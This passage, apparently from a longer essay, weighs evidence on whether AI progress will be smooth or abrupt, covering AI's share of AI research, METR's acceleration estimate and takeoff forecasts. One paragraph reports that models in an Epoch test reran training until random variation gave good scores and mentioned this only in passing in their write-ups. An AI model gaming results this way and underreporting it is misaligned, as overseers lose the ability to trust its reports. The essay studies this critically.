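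For most paid work, AI is somewhere in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's rubric gives credit for partial success, so the score should rise more smoothly than a count of finished jobs. Hong and colleagues also note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade.

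### AI's effect on AI research

The most important evidence for the dispute concerns AI research itself, because a runaway process would start there. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it mainly measures how much work people were willing to hand over. A manager will hand over a kind of work once the AI is reliable enough at it, so this figure could also rise abruptly while reliability improves smoothly.

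METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses whether AI has affected the pace of progress. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuous measure, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

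By AI Impacts' formula, 1.9 years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of less than a year, so it is a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump. This isn't very reassuring, though, because large discontinuities are rare by this measure in fast-moving fields.

The figure of 1.9 is also uncertain, because different methods of analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure for models from all developers is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its figures suggested, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

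A twofold speed-up roughly matches Christiano's prediction, because AI that helps a good deal with research has arrived before AI that can do all of it. The speed-up also resembles Fermi's rising neutron count, a gradual change that warned of a sudden one. The important question now is how long the gap between the two kinds of AI will be. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. AISI is more cautious, noting that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

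A test by Epoch AI suggests that AI models still lack an important ability, which is to invent training methods as good as those of human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to match a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after allowing for tricks outside the rules and for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that helped.

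The models also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit. So an automated researcher that gets 15% of the way is probably much less than 15% as useful as a human one, which is again Yudkowsky's point.

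Two newer models, which had probably seen the published method in their training data, did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only difficulty. But Owen and Bye report that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Claude's 26% share of research work is compatible with its failure to invent a training method. Most research time goes on writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Inventing a method from scratch is another job with many steps, and the AI must do all of them well enough. If the table above is any guide, success at it could stay near zero for a while and then rise within a year or so.

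### Which premises hold up

The evidence strongly supports Christiano's claim that cruder versions come first. Models could do school mathematics before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they could do a few freelance projects before they could do two in five. Christiano also seems to have been right about investment, which has soared as AI has become more useful. The most capable systems so far are large neural networks, which fits Shah's view that AI wouldn't need anything like new physics.

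The evidence is weaker for the claim that a cruder AI is nearly as useful. The claim is true of some work, such as programming, where assistants that could finish only short tasks helped a lot because a person could check the code and do the rest. But for open mathematical problems, freelance projects and inventing new training methods, an AI that was nearly good enough was of very little use. Usefulness seems to grow gradually where people can divide a job into pieces, and abruptly where they can't. Christiano's argument holds only if most valuable work can be divided this way.

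The last step of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because gradual progress can be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which progress is continuous but AI takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Cotra's extrapolation is even faster and would leave almost no time for world output to double over four years first. Christiano himself reportedly used to say that if human-level AI arrived within ten years, takeoff would probably be fast.

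### Why fast adoption settles neither side

Suppose someone in 2021 gave coding assistants an 80% chance of spreading abruptly if AI improved smoothly, since many programmers have similar needs, and a 90% chance if AI performance was going to jump. Programmers then adopt the assistants within a few years. That outcome is only 1.125 times as likely with a jump as without one, so it raises Shah's starting estimate of a jump from 5% to 5.6%. The 80% and 90% are invented, but people who expect gradual progress have no reason to make the 80% much lower, because solar panels in Pakistan and digital cameras spread abruptly without any jump in performance.

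Fast adoption does count against the claim that organisations will always take decades to absorb AI, but it matters which organisations are adopting. A software company that starts using coding agents in a few months is poor evidence of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

Slow adoption would also be a poor guide to whether AI's abilities will jump. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow because organisations take a long time to change, and Yudkowsky expects this because regulators do.
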